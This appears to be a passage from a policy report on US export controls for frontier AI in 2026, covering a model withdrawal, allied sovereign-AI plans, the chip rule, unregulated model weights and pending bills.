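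A country that wants a model the US government can't withdraw therefore has to train one or download open weights. To train one, Europe would have to rely largely on the French developer Mistral. Its models lagged the American ones, and it was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion. Open weights are available immediately, but the best ones are Chinese. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested that Europe work with like-minded countries and develop smaller models that need less power, without trying to match the largest American systems.

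These statements are good evidence that foreign politicians were alarmed, but weak evidence that their countries will move away from American models. Many of the moves that looked like responses had started earlier. The European Commission presented its plan for technological independence on June 3, nine days before Lutnick's letter, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had already begun moving public agencies off Microsoft's systems. According to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026), the UK and the EU were lobbying for exemptions from the American order by June 22. Since they were asking for the models back, they had evidently not found a replacement.

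The shutdown did not visibly slow the Gulf projects either. The UAE accepted closer ties to American export law a month later, and its embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the July regulation as formal recognition that the country is one of America's most trusted technology partners.

Signed contracts would be better evidence of the controls' effect than speeches, but access returned after 18 days, which gave customers little time to switch suppliers, and new data centers take years to build. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, expects the damage to come slowly, as allies reduce their dependence on a supplier that has shown it can cut them off. That is plausible, but the EU's plans are cautious. The Commission wants to triple Europe's data center capacity in five to seven years and has not confirmed how it will pay for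 this. Under its proposals, only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control, and American companies could still compete for the rest.

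## What does US policy now say about sending frontier AI abroad?

As of December 2026, US policy encourages companies to sell American AI abroad and requires licenses for many of the chips that rivals would need to train their own models. No general rule restricts the export of a closed model's weights. An American developer can copy them to a server in Abu Dhabi without getting a license or meeting any federal security standard, unless the recipient is blacklisted or BIS has told the developer in writing that the export needs a license.

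| Instrument | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Statement of policy | Calls for exports of American AI to allies |
| American AI Exports Program | Voluntary for companies | Government help in selling packages of chips, models and applications |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Government review of the strongest new models before release |
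| January 2026 policy on chips for China | Binding | Case-by-case licenses for some chips |
| July 2026 rule on the United Arab Emirates | Binding | Lets named companies import chips without a license |
| November 2026 rule | Binding | Chips for data centers that serve companies from countries of concern, and chips for five named countries |
| Is-informed letters | Binding on the company that receives one | Any export BIS names; Commerce withdrew the June 2026 letter |
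| Remote Access Security Act and other bills | Proposed | Remote use, theft of model abilities, testing before release |

### Selling the whole stack

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, two months after it rejected the diffusion rule. The administration argued that if American companies did not meet foreign demand for AI, other countries would buy from America's rivals. The plan's proposals for tighter export controls concerned chips and chipmaking equipment.

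The same day, President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages to the Commerce Department, and the government helps sell those it selects. Each package must include chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The companies also name the countries they want to sell to and explain who will build, own and operate the data centers. Federal help can include loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political risk.

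The order requires security measures for the models but sets no standard for those measures. The Action Plan had called for deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements", which Commerce could write into each package. A foreign buyer who wants a cheap American loan has a reason to accept the requirements, much as data centers that wanted chips would have accepted the conditions in the diffusion rule. But a developer that pays for its own foreign data center doesn't need the program and can ignore its terms.

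Packages must also comply with export controls, but the controls no longer stop an Emirati customer from getting its own copy of a frontier model. The government might help finance the sale. The order does not specify whether buyers should get the weights or only access to a model that the American developer runs.

### Showing new models to the government

The June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mostly concerns cybersecurity. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists better federal defenses, more prosecution of AI-enabled crime, and a voluntary process for releasing frontier models among the order's aims. Under that process, a developer gives the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order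 shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

The order cannot be used to create a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. An analysis on Mondaq nonetheless predicts that participation will become nearly compulsory, because developers that stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. Taking part does not guarantee that a developer will avoid restrictions either. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce restricted Claude Fable 5, which the government had reportedly helped to test.

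The order's text could not have reflected that dispute, because it is almost identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22 (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

Officials then improvised. On June 26, the day Commerce let selected American institutions use Claude Mythos 5 again, a second developer announced a staged release. It had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was offering them first to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. The company called this a "short-term step" toward "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to Mayer Brown.

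A process of that kind now exists. The companies at a White House meeting in August agreed to a framework that officials had spent two months writing, and the administration does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. The threshold for coverage is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

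Secrecy makes it harder for developers to design a model that falls just below the threshold, as they could have done with the diffusion rule's published line of 10^26 operations. But companies that weren't invited to the meetings don't know what the framework requires, so they can't prepare for it.

Foreign customers know even less. A bank in Paris can't tell whether it will get the next American model on the day of release or weeks after a list of American partners does. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

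The framework is supposed to include rules on cybersecurity and insider threats for the period when officials have access to a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that reviewed models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. If officials receive the weights and not just access, the review creates another copy that a foreign intelligence service could try to steal. These protections don't appear to cover a model hosted in a data center abroad after the developer has released it.

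### Limiting the chips instead

The November 2026 rule is the main binding measure, and it controls hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to stop companies based in countries of concern from using advanced American chips remotely to train or run advanced models. The rule's text uses "super intelligence" or "SI" because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage.

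The rule requires a license to send such chips to any foreign data center if the exporter knows that the data center will supply significant computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews these applications case by case. The license requirement also continues after delivery. If a cloud company in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Shenzhen firm, the cloud company then needs a license, even though the chips have not moved.

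"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that defined a controlled model under the diffusion rule. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 13 months. A Chinese company that wants to train a leading model abroad therefore has to rent far more computing power than the threshold, and its provider has to ask BIS first.

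The rule is better at protecting the newest models' lead than at keeping older abilities scarce. If new methods cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a cluster just under the limit in January 2027 could match a January 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations after about three and a half months of training. It would take longer if small runs gain less from new methods.

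An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one. A customer could still rent smaller clusters from unrelated companies, but chips that train one model must exchange results constantly, which is slow between distant sites. If the customer connected the clusters, BIS might also treat them as linked.

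The chip rule does much less to stop someone from running a stolen model. Training takes thousands of chips, but about 13 H100s can hold a one-terabyte model, so a thief could run more than 50 copies on rented chips without the provider reaching the threshold. A control on weights would target the use of trained models, which the chip rule mostly doesn't restrict, though a thief would ignore the license requirement.

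BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or videos to show people on shopping sites and social media, because it judged that they did not pose the same threat. The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business, but it makes enforcement harder because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model. A provider relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

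Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to such companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat should worry operators that need Nvidia's next generation of chips more than those content with their present hardware. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so some operators may dispute that they did anything wrong.

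### Five countries, and the chips already in reach

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS has posted instructions for the reports and warned that the instructions may change. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

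The older license requirements for arms-embargoed countries and many others, including Saudi Arabia, apply again. A company in Poland, which the diffusion rule would have put under a quota, can usually buy the chips without a license as long as it doesn't serve customers from countries of concern.

A third part of the rule covers chips that rivals design themselves. Factories that make the most advanced processors must presume that a customer's design is a controlled AI chip unless there is good evidence that it isn't. BIS has now given designers in countries that face a license requirement fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Without this change, a Chinese company that couldn't rent American chips might have ordered similar ones from a foreign factory.

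Chinese developers still have two large sources of computing power. The rule applies when chips leave the United States or change use abroad, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The January 2026 policy also lets BIS approve sales of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, directly to China. A seller can ship up to half as much of each product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers (Federal Register). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales will help Chinese developers build better models. How much the November rule slows these developers therefore depends partly on how many licenses BIS grants for chips inside China.

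### What no instrument covers

None of these measures requires a developer to tell the government that it has put a frontier model's weights in another country. No public standard sets how well the host must guard the weights, and the developer has no general duty to tell BIS if they disappear. In most cases, the developer can also license a copy to a foreign company without government permission. On the control list alone, that includes an ordinary Chinese software company that is not blacklisted and has no military ties, although the leading developers have strong commercial reasons to refuse and BIS could stop the sale with a letter.

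BIS can close this gap without Congress. It created the entry for weights in January 2025 under its existing powers and could write another. It probably lacks power over remote use, which the pending Remote Access Security Act would give it. The Senate version of the bill is S. 3519 (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*).

Another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, covers foreign adversaries who extract the key technical features of closed American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on April 22, 2026, a week after its introduction (Congress Docket, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The text from the U.S. Congress defines a closed model partly by its proprietary weights, but the bill is aimed at people who take a model's abilities and wouldn't stop the owner from sending a copy abroad. In August, two senators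 introduced four bills to tighten export controls, track China's AI abilities and protect American technology from espionage, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

Some lawmakers want to regulate the models themselves. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal to make developers join a federal evaluation program and hand over weights, code and training data on request. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different threshold, but only Congress could adopt it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a later draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan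 moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill that month.

A power to block a release would go further than the diffusion rule, which never restricted what a developer could offer at home. But it might not set terms for storing an approved model overseas. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

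### Should the government control weights again?

In 2024, lawmakers from both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act, the most direct attempt to cover model weights in statute. It would have given BIS explicit authority over exports of certain AI systems, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. In *AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum accepted that the bill and an early version of the Remote Access Security Act would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop military equipment and AI. But it expected both bills to also hold back AI development in the United States, and urged lawmakers to weigh the two effects.

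The controls could do harm at home, although BIS avoided much of it in 2025 by exempting laboratories' foreign staff and companies from listed countries. Opponents' stronger argument is that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. A hospital in Brazil that can't get an American model can download a Chinese one today that is nearly as capable, and the American company loses a customer. This is the Action Plan's reasoning about exports in general, and it is a good argument against refusing licenses to ordinary buyers.

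That argument is weaker against security conditions. A rule could leave the hospital free to buy and still require whoever stores the weights to restrict access to them and report any theft. The developer would pay for some guards and engineering, a small expense compared with training a frontier model. The expense might matter more for a small site in a poor country, where it could make local hosting unprofitable. Supporters of controls can also point out that the government now offers to help sell American models abroad while leaving their protection to contracts the public can't see.

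The administration could reply that those contracts suit each site better than a general rule would, and that developers already want to protect their most valuable property. The largest American developers probably do. That motive is less reliable when a sale depends on a foreign partner who wants looser terms, or when a developer needs the revenue.

Mayer Brown has suggested a temporary 0Y521 listing, which would let BIS try a control for a year before committing to one. Anyone who wants the entry for weights restored can ask for it in comments on the November rule, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027. BIS treated the entry's deletion as a formality, and commenters would have to persuade it that weights need their own rule.
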